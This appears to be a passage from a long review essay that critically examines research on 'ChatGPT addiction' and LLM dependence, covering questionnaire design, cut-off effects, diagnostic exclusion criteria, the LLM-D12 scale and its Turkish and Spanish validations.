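They conclude that research on ChatGPT and similar chatbots does not provide this evidence. According to the newspaper Bursa, the studies they reviewed showed no severe dysfunction and no deterioration in personal or professional relationships, and frequent use often went with curiosity, a wish to learn or healthy ways of coping. Bursa also writes that they "categorically" refute the idea of AI addiction. This overstates the result, because a lack of robust evidence for a disorder doesn't prove that the disorder doesn't exist. The title of their own article blurs this difference too.

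Lastly, they warn that a wrong label could lead people to receive treatment they don't need and governments to over-regulate tools that have many benefits. Bursa also warns of stigma. These harms seem most likely when people use chatbots for help with tasks. An employee with dyslexia who drafts every message with a chatbot might meet a questionnaire's criteria for dependence, and a well-meaning therapist could then take away the tool she needs to do her job. A wrong label would probably matter less for someone whose marriage is failing because of a chatbot companion, since that person needs help whatever the problem is called. All of these harms are predictions, and so is the opposing concern that clinics will miss patients if the label isn't used.

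### How rewording can produce an addiction

The criticism of the questionnaires is part of an older dispute about the confirmatory approach, in which researchers reword substance-use criteria to fit one new activity after another. Van Rooij and Prause (2014), in *A critical review of "Internet addiction" criteria*, called it a "me too" approach. Kardefelt-Winther (2015), in *Commentary on: Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, objected that such research lacked a theory of the behaviour it studied.

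In practice, a researcher takes a list of addiction symptoms, swaps in the new activity, and gives the resulting questions to a few hundred people. The researcher checks that the answers correlate with one another and that high scorers are also more anxious or lonely, then chooses a cut-off and reports how many people fall above it. These steps can all succeed even if nobody in the sample is ill, because the researcher has assumed from the start that the symptoms mean the same thing in the new activity.

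Addiction questionnaires are often adapted more than once by changing the name of the activity. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* describes how the most popular questionnaire on social media addiction was made by replacing "Facebook" with "social media" in an earlier one. Montag and colleagues mention a ChatGPT scale modelled on the symptoms of Internet Gaming Disorder, and ask whether reusing a test this way can capture what is specific to chatbots. For example, one of the nine symptoms of the gaming disorder is lying about the extent of use. A gambler who lies about his losses is usually hiding a problem, but a student may lie about using a chatbot only because a lecturer has banned AI.

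There is also evidence that some of the borrowed signs of addiction accompany better wellbeing. In the same study of 2,761 pupils in Spain, salience and tolerance were associated with less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and with higher life satisfaction and self-esteem. The other four components, including conflict and relapse, showed the opposite pattern. Adding all six into a single score therefore mixes signs of enthusiasm with signs of trouble, at least for teenagers on social media.

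### Addicted to friends

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, tried the confirmatory approach on spending time with friends, which nobody considers a disease. They reworded four published scales about Facebook and social media to refer to time with friends instead. One of the four had already been adapted from a questionnaire on alcohol craving. The new questionnaire had 37 statements, such as "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". The 807 participants, recruited through British universities, rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

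The questionnaire performed well by the field's usual standards. Its items fell into three groups, about thinking of friends, disruption to life and emotional reactions, and further data supported this grouping. People who took it again four weeks later gave similar answers, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.86. High scorers spent more time with friends and took more risks with their health. Satchell and colleagues then applied a scoring rule from research on social media addiction, which classified 558 of the 807 people (69%) as addicted to their friends. They meant this as satire and wrote that nobody should create such a diagnosis.

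The 69% is calculated correctly, but it depends heavily on the scoring. People counted as addicted if they scored 3 or more on at least 19 of the 37 items, and a 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree". The average participant reached 3 on about 22 items and so counted as addicted. Satchell and colleagues also made the rule more lenient when they adapted it from a Facebook scale. The original requires four of six items, or two thirds, while 19 of 37 is barely half. A two-thirds rule would have labelled a little over a third of the sample as addicted, according to a rough calculation from the reported mean and spread that assumes a bell-shaped distribution. The Facebook scale also measures how often something has happened in the past year, so a middling answer there indicates at least some of the symptom, whereas a neutral answer about friends does not.

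When Satchell and colleagues instead required a score of 3 or more on every item, only five people (0.62%) qualified. Changing the cut-off alone moved the share classed as addicted from under 1% to over two thirds. Much of what made participants "addicts" was ordinary sociability, as they scored much higher on thinking about friends (an average of 3.34 out of 5) than on disruption to their lives (2.37).

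A borrowed framework can still give a negative result if the threshold is high enough. Satchell and colleagues mention a 2018 study that also copied the methods of gaming research to study people who play Star Wars card, dice and miniatures games. The players' motives resembled those of video gamers, but the researchers could not classify regular players as pathologically addicted.

Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, makes much the same point in defence of his components model. He argues that different behaviours count as addictions because they share symptoms, and that a behaviour without those symptoms should be called something else. He blames inflated figures on questionnaires with low cut-offs, since very few people have all six components.

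This answers the 69% figure well, but it does less to defend the published research, because Griffiths thinks most studies have probably overestimated how common behavioural addictions are. He also points out that surveys of gaming, exercise and other behaviours mostly followed case studies of people in difficulty, so researchers did not choose those behaviours at random. That defence is weaker for chatbots, because four chatbot addiction questionnaires already existed when hardly any cases of patients had been published.

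### A stricter definition

In *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors*, Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017) wanted to stop the spread of newly proposed addictions before it discredited the whole field. They cite papers proposing addictions to studying, dancing and fortune-telling. Billieux, a co-author, later co-wrote the article on ChatGPT.

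Their definition, as summarised in *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, requires serious functional impairment or distress that the behaviour itself causes and that persists over time. The behaviour must also be clearly different from normal or merely passionate involvement. Even then, four exclusions can rule out an addiction. They remove quite different kinds of heavy chatbot user:

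- **Another disorder explains the behaviour better.** A woman becomes severely depressed, stops going out, and only then starts talking to a chatbot all day. Her doctor should treat the depression, and the heavy use may end with it. The exclusion is harder to apply when low mood and chatbot use have grown together for months and nobody knows which came first.
- **The harm results from a wilful choice.** The usual example is elite sport, where athletes accept injuries and a narrow life for the sake of winning. A man who builds a business with chatbots and lets his friendships lapse has made a similar trade, provided he could stop if he wanted to. Someone who deletes the app every Sunday and reinstalls it every Monday hasn't.
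- **The involvement is intense but does no serious harm.** A student spends a whole summer writing a fantasy epic with a chatbot and sees little of her friends. In the autumn she goes back to her lectures and passes her exams.
- **The behaviour is a way of coping.** After a divorce, a man talks to a chatbot every night because it makes the evenings bearable. On this rule he isn't addicted, even if he sleeps badly and his work suffers.

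The coping exclusion matters most for chatbots. People who use them for emotional support, or who turn to a companion because they are lonely, are coping more or less by definition. A strict reading would rule out most relational dependence before anyone had examined it, however harmful it was. The exclusion applies to far fewer cases of task help, since a programmer under no particular strain isn't coping with anything.

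Griffiths objects to every exclusion except the one for harmless involvement. He argues that doctors who applied the others to alcohol would diagnose very few alcoholics, because many alcoholics drink to cope, many have depression or another underlying disorder, and nearly all took their first drink by choice. He adds that a well-known model of problem gambling, co-written by one of Kardefelt-Winther's co-authors, explicitly treats some cases as the result of other problems.

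He is right about coping, because a reason for starting doesn't show that a person can stop. It would be strange to diagnose the drinker but not the chatbot user when both started in order to cope and both have lost their jobs. His objection to the wilful-choice rule is less convincing, because the athlete chooses to continue as well as to start, and continued choice is a fair test of whether someone has lost control. The rule about other disorders is also defensible if doctors read it as narrowly as the DSM-5 exclusion for manic episodes, which doesn't rule out every gambler who is depressed.

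Dropping the coping exclusion would change little in the rest of the definition. In their reply to commentaries, *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* (2017), the same team stressed significant and persistent functional impairment, and Griffiths agrees that sustained harm is the key issue. Research on maladaptive daydreaming suggests that this standard can be met. Researchers in that field also worried at first that they might turn a common mental activity into an illness. According to *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, many studies have since distinguished maladaptive daydreaming from normal daydreaming by its effects on daily functioning, social relations and health.

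### Conditions for admitting a new addiction

Brand, Rumpf and colleagues (2020), in *Which conditions should be considered as disorders*, proposed criteria for classing further behaviours as disorders alongside gambling and gaming. Billieux was also an author, so not all critics of "ChatGPT addiction" reject the idea of behavioural addiction. Under these criteria, a behaviour must first fit the ICD-11 guidelines for gaming disorder. It must then pass the three tests the nose-spray researchers used, which cover clinical relevance, theory and mechanism. The full tests are stricter than the short version suggests.

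To establish clinical relevance, Brand and colleagues require multiple studies, some of them with people seeking treatment, and evidence that the patients' problems come from this particular behaviour. The evidence on chatbots covers only a few individual patients. Brand and colleagues also require that a theoretical model of addiction describe the behaviour better than alternatives such as an impulse-control disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treuer and Incze showed that an addiction model could be made to fit their patient, but not that it fitted better than the alternatives.

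The test of mechanism requires evidence, from several methods and several research groups, that the processes behind other addictions also operate in chatbot use. Brand and colleagues say that a handful of studies with a new screening questionnaire is not enough. The chatbot literature that Vasiliu found is close to this description.

Brand and colleagues thought that problematic pornography use and compulsive shopping could already fit the category. They were less sure about social media, because researchers had documented less functional impairment than for other behavioural addictions, even though Facebook was already sixteen years old. Chatbots have had a quarter of that time, so it is not surprising that they haven't passed the same test. But this judgement is about when to recognise a category, and a clinic can still treat a person who can't stop using a chatbot.

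### The precedent of gaming disorder

Supporters of the addiction label can reply that gaming disorder entered ICD-11 despite the same objections. Two years earlier, *Video game addiction* (2017) had called the proposed diagnoses premature, arguing that approaches taken from substance abuse research might not suit media, that clinical impairment might be low, and that the label would have effects outside the clinic.

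The criteria for gambling disorder and gaming disorder were also borrowed from substance addiction, so anyone who accepts those diagnoses cannot reject chatbot addiction merely because of where its criteria came from. This rules out one version of the critics' argument.

The recognition of gaming disorder gives less support to a chatbot addiction label than it seems to. The WHO recognised the disorder while experts still disagreed, which doesn't prove that the earlier critics were wrong. It also left some of the signs they had attacked out of its required features. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* attributes the absence of salience and tolerance from the core of the ICD-11 definition to their limited clinical value. Recognition therefore depended partly on dropping the features that made the confirmatory approach so easy to ridicule. Gaming is also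 a case where the proposal succeeded, whereas neither diagnostic manual lists fortune-telling or dancing as a disorder, despite similar proposals.

The main difference is that gaming had a large body of research and an established group of patients, while chatbots do not. The comparison shows that chatbot addiction could one day earn recognition, but not that it already has.

### Evidence since early 2025

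The other reply is that the lack of evidence of harm matters only to the extent that the early studies could have detected such harm. A survey of students attending lectures will probably miss anyone who dropped out because of a chatbot. A disorder that affected one user in a thousand would be very hard to detect in a sample of a few hundred, yet hundreds of thousands of people worldwide would have it. The lack of evidence in the early research was therefore a weak reason to doubt that rare, severe cases existed, but it was better evidence against the idea that heavy use in general is an addiction.

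Since then, the Venice case and the user reports collected by Shen and colleagues have made it hard to say confidently that nobody is becoming addicted. Neither the case nor the reports are documented well enough to settle whether the label is justified.

Newer surveys and experiments also lack the evidence of impaired control or functional impairment that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues had asked for. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (2026) cites a study in Bogotá in which young adults, under certain conditions, found generative AI more reinforcing than money. This suggests a strong pull, but a person can want something very much and still be able to stop. The paper also cites a study of Danish high school students in which those who used chatbots for friend-like conversations were lonelier than non-users. This links loneliness to friend-like chatbot use, but it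 does not show that the students had trouble controlling their use or functioning in daily life.

The largest gap in the evidence for chatbot addiction is about whether the problem lasts, and older proposed behavioural addictions have the same gap. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026), a review covering gaming, eating, sex, buying, working and exercise, reports that the field still lacks rigorous longitudinal studies of how stable these problems are and how much they impair people. One five-year study it cites found that excessive involvement was often transient. Critics can't fairly demand evidence for chatbots that is still incomplete for gaming, but the five-year result gives them a good reason to wait before accepting the label, since someone who uses a new chatbot every night may lose interest within a few months without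 treatment.

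## The view that dependence on LLMs needs its own concept

Someone can ask a chatbot about every decision they make and never try to stop. Addiction criteria would probably not identify this person, because the criteria are based on loss of control. Critics of those criteria do not offer another name for the problem, if it is one. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, took a first step towards a separate concept, although they still used the language of addiction.

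### From addiction to dependency

Their article offers arguments and research questions rather than new data. By "addiction" they mean a tendency towards dependent behaviour, and they do not claim that it meets diagnostic criteria. They still compare ChatGPT use with established signs of addiction, sometimes loosely. For example, they link losing track of time in an absorbing session to tolerance, but a person can lose track of time without needing more chatbot use to get the same effect.

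Two ideas in the article suggested that dependence on LLMs may need a concept other than addiction. The first was a distinction between functional dependence, such as relying on ChatGPT to draft emails, and socio-emotional dependence, such as seeking comfort from it. The second was the question of whether Griffiths's six components describe dependence on AI well enough, or whether researchers need new dimensions.

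The same three researchers and a larger team answered that question later in the year in *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025). They consider it a conceptual limitation that most existing questionnaires build on addiction symptoms, and they worry that clinical criteria would pathologise people who use an LLM for efficiency or comfort and come to no harm. They instead use "dependency" to mean habitual and often uncritical reliance that may or may not become a problem.

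### What keeps people using an LLM

On this view, addiction frameworks leave out several processes that draw people back to LLMs. One is self-specific feedback, meaning replies that fit the user's history, feelings and sense of self. Someone who complained about a difficult sister last month may get advice this week that takes her into account, and may come to feel that the chatbot knows them.

Instrumental success can lead to dependence because the chatbot produces useful results. For example, a consultant uses a chatbot to finish a report in half the time, feels pleased, and takes on another client. A few months later, she cannot manage her workload without it. People can also come to depend on a chatbot for decisions, since asking is easier than weighing up the options, and a person who always asks may lose confidence in their own judgement.

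Pseudosocial bonding is a one-sided relationship that feels mutual, like a viewer's bond with a television presenter, except that the chatbot replies. *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* explains the appeal of this bond with social exchange theory, which holds that people keep up relationships whose rewards outweigh their burdens. A chatbot gives attention at any hour and needs almost nothing in return. The last process is flow, which means being so absorbed in a task that one stops noticing time. Flow is more likely when a task is neither too easy nor too hard and feedback is immediate, and a chatbot can help with both.

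These explanations are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from other technologies. Yankouskaya and colleagues themselves wrote that it was still unclear whether people form one-sided relationships with ChatGPT. Addiction frameworks also cover some of these factors already. Gamers experience flow too, and the I-PACE model can include many kinds of emotional response. The clearest omission is instrumental success, because chatbots help people finish their work and slot machines don't. But even if the frameworks don't fully explain what drives the behaviour, that doesn't show that their criteria are wrong.

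### Building the LLM-D12

Yankouskaya and colleagues wrote 26 statements to measure dependency on LLMs. Six were about personal relevance, seven about one-sided social bonds, six about productivity and seven about relying on an LLM for decisions. Respondents chose one of six answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. After a pilot with 27 people, the team surveyed LLM users in the UK in March and April 2025 and analysed answers from 526 of them. The average age of these 526 people was about 28.

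They first checked whether people with higher overall scores also tended to give higher answers to each statement, and dropped seven statements that failed. They then split the sample at random into two halves of 263. In one half they ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. They dropped another seven statements that fitted poorly or overlapped with others, and the remaining 12 formed two groups instead of the four they had planned.

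| Instrumental dependence | Relational dependence |
|---|---|
| Feels less confident making decisions without it | Shares details of their private life with it |
| Loses track of time while using it | Treats it as a genuine companion |
| Finds tasks more rewarding with it | Feels less alone when needing someone to talk to |
| Asks it about decisions they could make themselves | Finds that it makes socialising more interesting |
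| Goes to it first for help with decisions | Uses it solely as a tool (scored in reverse) |
| Feels uneasy making decisions without it | Feels less need to talk to other people |

Four of the six instrumental statements are about decisions. A programmer who has an LLM write code all day but never asks it what to do could therefore score fairly low, even though "instrumental dependence" sounds like it describes exactly that person.

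In the second half of the sample, which was used to confirm the result, the two-group model fitted reasonably well and a single-group model fitted much worse. This test was not entirely independent, because the methods section describes a first round of item selection on the full sample. Answers within each subscale were consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for instrumental dependence and 0.91 for relational dependence, where 1 is the maximum.

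The two forms are distinct but closely related. One standard test requires each factor to share more variance with its own items than with the other factor. Instrumental dependence barely passed, with 0.504 for its own items and 0.503 for the other factor. The second figure implies a correlation of about 0.71 between the two forms, so people who score high on one will often score high on the other.

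Both scores rose with trust in the LLM, favourable attitudes to AI and scores on a short internet addiction test. People who enjoy effortful thinking scored slightly lower on instrumental dependence but not on relational dependence. The two types of dependence differed most clearly in how people used the LLM. Frequent use was more closely tied to instrumental dependence, while using it on a phone and speaking to it were more closely tied to relational dependence. People who talked to the LLM as well as typing scored about five points higher on the relational subscale, which runs from 6 to 36, and about two and a half points higher on the instrumental one.

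### The discarded addiction questions

Several of the discarded statements described symptoms like those of internet or social media addiction, such as losing control over time. Yankouskaya and colleagues take the poor performance of these statements as evidence that dependence on LLMs is a new pattern rather than a subtype of an existing addiction.

The wording of the statements is a simpler explanation. All seven that failed the first check were reverse-worded, meaning that a dependent person would disagree with them. Only one of the eight reverse-worded statements remained. The item on control originally described spending more time than planned, but after the pilot the team changed it to spending exactly the time needed, to make it less confrontational. Respondents often answer reversed statements inconsistently, so this result is weak evidence about whether dependent users lose control.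 A plain question about failed attempts to cut down might have worked well.

One directly worded statement also fitted poorly, and its label suggests it was about having less time for the rest of life. This poor fit gives the argument some support. But the final scale kept statements about losing track of time and feeling uneasy without the LLM, both of which an addiction researcher would recognise.

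The link with internet addiction also fits the argument poorly. It was stronger for instrumental than for relational dependence, although the team describes instrumental dependence as deliberate use of a tool to solve problems, not as compulsive use.

### The Turkish and Spanish versions

Two translations of the scale followed. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) tested the scale on adults in Turkey, about two thirds of them students. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested it on adults in Spain who used an LLM almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one. The average scores in the last row are sums of the published averages for each statement.

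| | UK original | Turkish version | Spanish version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 526 | 387 | 386 |
| Statements kept | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Comparative fit index (0.95 or more is good) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Root mean square error (0.08 or less is adequate) | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.10 |
| Alpha, instrumental | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Alpha, relational | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Average instrumental score (6 to 36) | 21 | 14 | 16 |

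The two-factor model fit the answers from both countries, but less well in Spain, where one fit measure was only acceptable and the other, an error measure, missed the usual limit. Tran and colleagues argue that this error measure tends to exaggerate misfit in small models like this one. Two factors still described the Spanish answers much better than one. Tran and colleagues also report that an Arabic version had the same structure.

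The remaining reverse-worded statement, about using the LLM only as a tool, was the weakest item in Spain, and the Turkish team removed it. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues suggest the wording may have confused people, or people may find it hard to separate the practical and social sides of their use.

The Turkish team also gave 55 people the questionnaire again after a week. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.70 for both subscales, which is modest for a supposedly established habit. Scores on the satirical "friend addiction" questionnaire by Satchell and colleagues were slightly more stable over four weeks.

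Evidence that the two forms have different correlates was mixed. As in the UK, phone users in Spain scored higher on relational dependence but not on instrumental dependence. However, trust, internet addiction and attitudes to AI predicted both forms about equally well in Spain, unlike in the UK.

### Functional and existential dependence

An earlier questionnaire, the LLM Dependence Scale by Li and colleagues (2025), also has two factors. Tran and colleagues report that its 18 items measure functional and existential dependence. Functional dependence covers efficiency, task performance and decision support, and draws on a model of how people come to trust computers. Existential dependence covers identity, emotional regulation and companionship, and draws on theories of addiction.

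The two scales divide people slightly differently. A novelist who no longer feels like a writer without an LLM, but has never thought of it as a friend, might score high on existential dependence, which includes identity. The same novelist would probably score low on relational dependence on the LLM-D12.

More importantly, Li and colleagues see dependence as a progression from useful help to maladaptive reliance, while the LLM-D12 team doubts that a clinical framework suits the existential side of dependence at all. Both teams found two factors, though one worked from addiction theory and the other argued against it, so the number of factors cannot show which team is right.

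### Dependence without a threshold for harm

The LLM-D12 has no score above which dependence counts as harmful. Its developers say that dependency need not mean dysfunction, and that it is still unclear when supportive companionship becomes a problem. An advantage of having no cutoff is that nobody can use the scale to claim that two thirds of LLM users are ill, the kind of claim Satchell and colleagues made as a joke about people who like their friends.

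A high score is also hard to interpret. Yankouskaya and colleagues define instrumental dependence as a form of "overreliance", but none of the questionnaire's statements can show that someone relies on an LLM too much. A new manager who consults an LLM before every decision, and decides better as a result, would score high. To call this overreliance, a researcher would have to know how accurate the LLM's advice was and how well the manager would have done alone.

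Comparing people with the average does not solve the problem. The Spanish participants had to be heavy users or feel dependent to take part, yet their average instrumental score was about five points below the British average. British users may be more dependent, or just more willing to agree with the statements.

The scoring instructions create another difficulty by allowing users of the scale to add the two subscale scores into a total. Tran and colleagues rightly criticise other questionnaires for giving the same score to someone who uses an LLM to work faster and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. The LLM-D12 total can do this too, since a person who scores 30 for instrumental and 10 for relational dependence gets the same 40 as a person with the reverse.

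The greater need is for evidence about consequences. Apart from what the internet addiction test covers, none of the three studies measured whether high scorers had damaged their work, health or relationships, or lost skills.

### People who mix tasks and company

Many people do not separate their different uses of chatbots. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) cite a finding that 92.9% of students treated the chatbot as a companion in their conversations, while only 11.8% acknowledged using it for companionship.

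In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, not students specifically. When asked for their single main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. Among the 237 people who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one companionship conversation. The gap need not mean that people were hiding their reasons, because someone who mainly wants entertainment may still have had one such conversation.

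The 92.9% figure is doubtful in any case. Zhang and colleagues also report that only 47.8% of the people who gave another main reason had a companionship conversation, and the two figures can't both be right as described. Only about 133 people in the whole survey chose companionship as their main reason. Even if all of them had shared their chats, the overall share would be about 77%.

Other results from the survey are better evidence that people mix types of use. When participants described their relationship with their chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "partner", and 41% gave descriptions that fitted more than one type of use. In a later study of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), participants rated companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

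Character.AI is built around characters, so these figures do not show how often people who use ChatGPT for work also treat it as company. Lin and Hou's interviews with seven undergraduates who regularly used ChatGPT include a few examples. Some of the students used it for both coursework and stress. One used it to organise their thoughts, called it a tool and would not let it replace conversations with a partner. Another told ChatGPT things they would never tell their boyfriend.

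Mixed use makes it hard to sort people into task users and companion users. This is less of a problem for the LLM-D12, because the same person can score high on both subscales. Single conversations that serve both purposes are harder to classify. For example, a woman who asks an LLM whether to leave her husband wants help with a decision, and probably comfort as well. The LLM-D12 has no separate subscale for this kind of emotional support, and its statement about sharing private details captures it poorly, since people also share such details to get practical advice about an illness or a debt. In Spain, that statement was one of the weaker indicators of relational dependence.

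### Two dimensions and the addiction model

The two dimensions mainly describe what a person relies on an LLM for, such as tasks or company. The addiction model is about whether the person can stop and how continuing harms them, and either kind of dependence may or may not meet its criteria. One lawyer may depend on an LLM for drafting and put it away every evening, while another checks every trivial decision with it until four in the morning and has repeatedly tried to stop. Separating reliance for tasks from reliance for company therefore does not show that chatbots aren't addictive, just as the differences between poker and slot machines don't show that about gambling.

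The scale's developers have moved closer to this view. The Turkish paper, which Yankouskaya and Ali co-wrote, states that the LLM-D12 "aligns with the behavioral addiction framework" and captures salience, mood modification and withdrawal. The scale deliberately leaves out relapse, and Coşkun Aslan and colleagues advise researchers to add clinical criteria if they want to diagnose an addiction. On this reading, the scale complements an addiction assessment.

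The distinction is still useful because a single measure of heavy use would fail to separate two opposite associations, whatever explains them. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, while those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being.

The case for a separate concept of LLM dependence is strongest when people are harmed without losing control of their use. Someone may willingly hand over more and more decisions to an LLM, feel satisfied, and discover only when it is unavailable that they no longer trust their own judgement. This person would not meet ICD-11's criteria for gaming disorder because their control over use was never impaired. To show that such cases are common enough to need their own concept, researchers would have to follow LLM users over time and find that dependence scores predict lost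 skills or neglected relationships even among people with no symptoms of addiction.

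## What addiction questionnaires measure in chatbot users

In most research on chatbot addiction, people rate their agreement with a short list of statements, and researchers treat a high total score as the sign of a problem. Whether a high score does indicate a problem depends on the statements, many of which come from questionnaires about games, social media and smartphones.

### Rewording a questionnaire

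Yu and colleagues based the 11 items of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale on the DSM-5 criteria for Internet Gaming Disorder and tested them on 1,040 adults in Taiwan. Vasiliu reports that people answered the items consistently and gave similar answers when they retook the test. Men scored higher than women, and scores rose with depression and with time spent on ChatGPT.

A later study cited in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* found that people who scored high on a problematic ChatGPT use scale also tended to score high for gaming disorder. The same people may well struggle with both activities, but a scale built from gaming criteria would correlate somewhat with a gaming scale even if it measured only a readiness to agree with the kind of statement both scales use. Comparing totals between studies also requires checking the response format. Vasiliu reports four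 response options and a maximum score of 55, but eleven answers on a four-point scale can't add up to more than 44.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, based a scale for all generative AI (GenAI or GAI) on the gaming criteria, with one question per criterion. The first six rows of the table compare some of their questions with those of the Social Media Disorder Scale, which is also based on the gaming criteria. The last row compares the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, based on Griffiths's components model, with an AI version.

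| Sign | Social media question | AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | "cannot think of anything else" but using social media again | "found it difficult not to use GenAI" during something else, such as schoolwork |
| Tolerance | "wanted to spend more time on social media" and felt dissatisfied | "wanted to spend more time using GenAI" and felt dissatisfied |
| Withdrawal | "felt bad when you could not use social media" | "felt insecure if you couldn't access GenAI" |
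| Failed attempts to cut down | "tried to spend less time on social media, but failed" | "tried to reduce your use of GenAI, but failed" |
| Escape | "used social media to escape from negative feelings" | "used GenAI to take your mind off your problems" |
| Harm | Serious conflict with parents or siblings | "serious problems at school or at work" |
| Tolerance (Bergen) | "an urge to use social media more and more" | "an urge to use GAI more and more" |

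Some of these small changes affect what an answer means. The social media question on preoccupation is about thoughts, while the AI question is about using AI during another task, so a student who finds AI useful for essays could truthfully agree with it. The escape question fits gaming well, but someone who turns to a chatbot for emotional support may spend hours discussing their problems rather than taking their mind off them.

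The harm question, by contrast, is too narrow. It covers only school and work, and none of the other eight questions in Sun and colleagues' scale concerns damage to a relationship. A man whose marriage is ending over a companion chatbot could therefore report no serious harm. Participants agreed most with the preoccupation question and least with the one about serious problems, so a mid-range total score is more likely to reflect preoccupation than harm.

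The Bergen question was originally about Facebook, then about social media, and later about conversational AI. *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators* describes the latest version, in which the researchers replaced "conversational AI" with "generative AI" throughout.

Researchers have also adapted smartphone addiction questionnaires for AI. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, measured dependence among Chinese adolescents with five items adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* used a similar five-item scale, which includes feeling anxious and upset without AI. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI* used eight items, including "I rely too much on AI". Respondents must decide for themselves how much is too much, so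 a worried occasional user might agree more readily than a confident user who can't work without AI.

In 2024, Marriott and Pitardi studied AI friendship apps partly with seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. These items may still be valid for chatbot use, since people can crave company as well as food, but researchers need to check whether people who agree with an item about a chatbot have the problem it indicated in its original setting.

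### Features specific to chatbots

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale for Chinese college*, argued that scales adapted by changing only the name of the activity overlook what is distinctive about chatbots, such as handing over one's thinking. They interviewed 31 students who rated themselves as highly dependent and found two features that the older scales lacked, which they called "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing".

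Chen and colleagues wrote 51 items under eight headings and gave them to several hundred students. Factor analysis left 20 items in four groups: uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification and negative impact. Neither intimacy nor outsourcing kept its own category, though some of the material on thinking remained under negative impact. The starting list may partly explain this result, because factor analysis can only group the items researchers supply, and only nine covered intimacy and outsourcing, compared with 28 on salience, tolerance, withdrawal and relapse.

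Sun and colleagues also interviewed 12 users individually and others in two focus groups, but sorted what they said into the nine gaming categories. They later concluded that problematic AI use has a symptom structure similar to that of gaming disorder. This reasoning is close to circular, a problem Vasiliu also warns of.

They also compare problematic AI use to gaming by people who play to escape anxiety and depression. This conclusion has more independent support, because high scorers reported more loneliness, stress, rumination and attention problems. The scale therefore probably measures more than enthusiasm for AI. Whether it measures addiction or general distress is harder to tell, because unhappy people may agree more readily with negative statements.

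### When the concept and the questions disagree

The broadest look at these instruments is *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 scoping review by Dagnino and colleagues. They searched two large databases in July 2025, found 1,664 records and kept 37 peer-reviewed studies. Nearly all were surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time, with samples of 34 to 3,843 people. University students took part in 20 of the studies, and 17 studies came from China. Because many of the studies included students, a link between AI dependence and academic stress, for example, may reflect students under pressure more than chatbot users in general.

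Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies into three strands by how the researchers described the problem. Sixteen treated it as a behavioural addiction or compulsive use, nine as cognitive over-reliance and six as emotional dependence. Two studies fell into more than one strand, and eight gave no clear definition.

They then read the questionnaire items, where available, and judged what each study had measured. The table shows the number of studies in each cell. A few studies appear in more than one cell, and most studies that only developed a scale are not included.

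| What researchers set out to study | Addiction items | Over-reliance items | Emotional dependence items | Mixed, unclear or unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cognitive over-reliance | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Emotional dependence | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No clear definition | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers stated a concept in 29 entries, and their items matched it in only 10. This count is a little harsh, because some of the mixed questionnaires include some suitable items. The classification also depends on the reviewers' judgement, as they acknowledge.

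The total score on one questionnaire about dependence in learning doesn't distinguish compulsive use from emotional attachment or preference. The questionnaire's items include finding it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, regarding ChatGPT as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. A compulsive user, a lonely user and someone who has given up on search engines could each agree strongly with a different item and get the same total.

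The Dependence on Artificial Intelligence Scale draws on DSM-5 but covers worries such as becoming obsolete and not appearing up to date. Five other studies in the review reused it, some to measure compulsive use and others to measure over-reliance. An accountant who fears that AI will take her job could score high on parts of the scale even if she hardly uses AI.

Some researchers acknowledge such limits. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* reports the unexpected finding that students who scored higher for AI dependence were less inclined to avoid uncomfortable thoughts and feelings. One explanation the researchers offer is that their scale does not measure addiction in the narrow clinical sense. It includes feeling insecure without AI and feeling pressure to compete, which may be common among students who are working hard.

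It would help to score different problems separately. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* uses a 22-item scale with subscales for emotional, functional and cognitive dependence and for loss of control. But a student who delegates nearly all coursework because AI does it faster would still get a higher overall score, whether or not they could do the work themselves.

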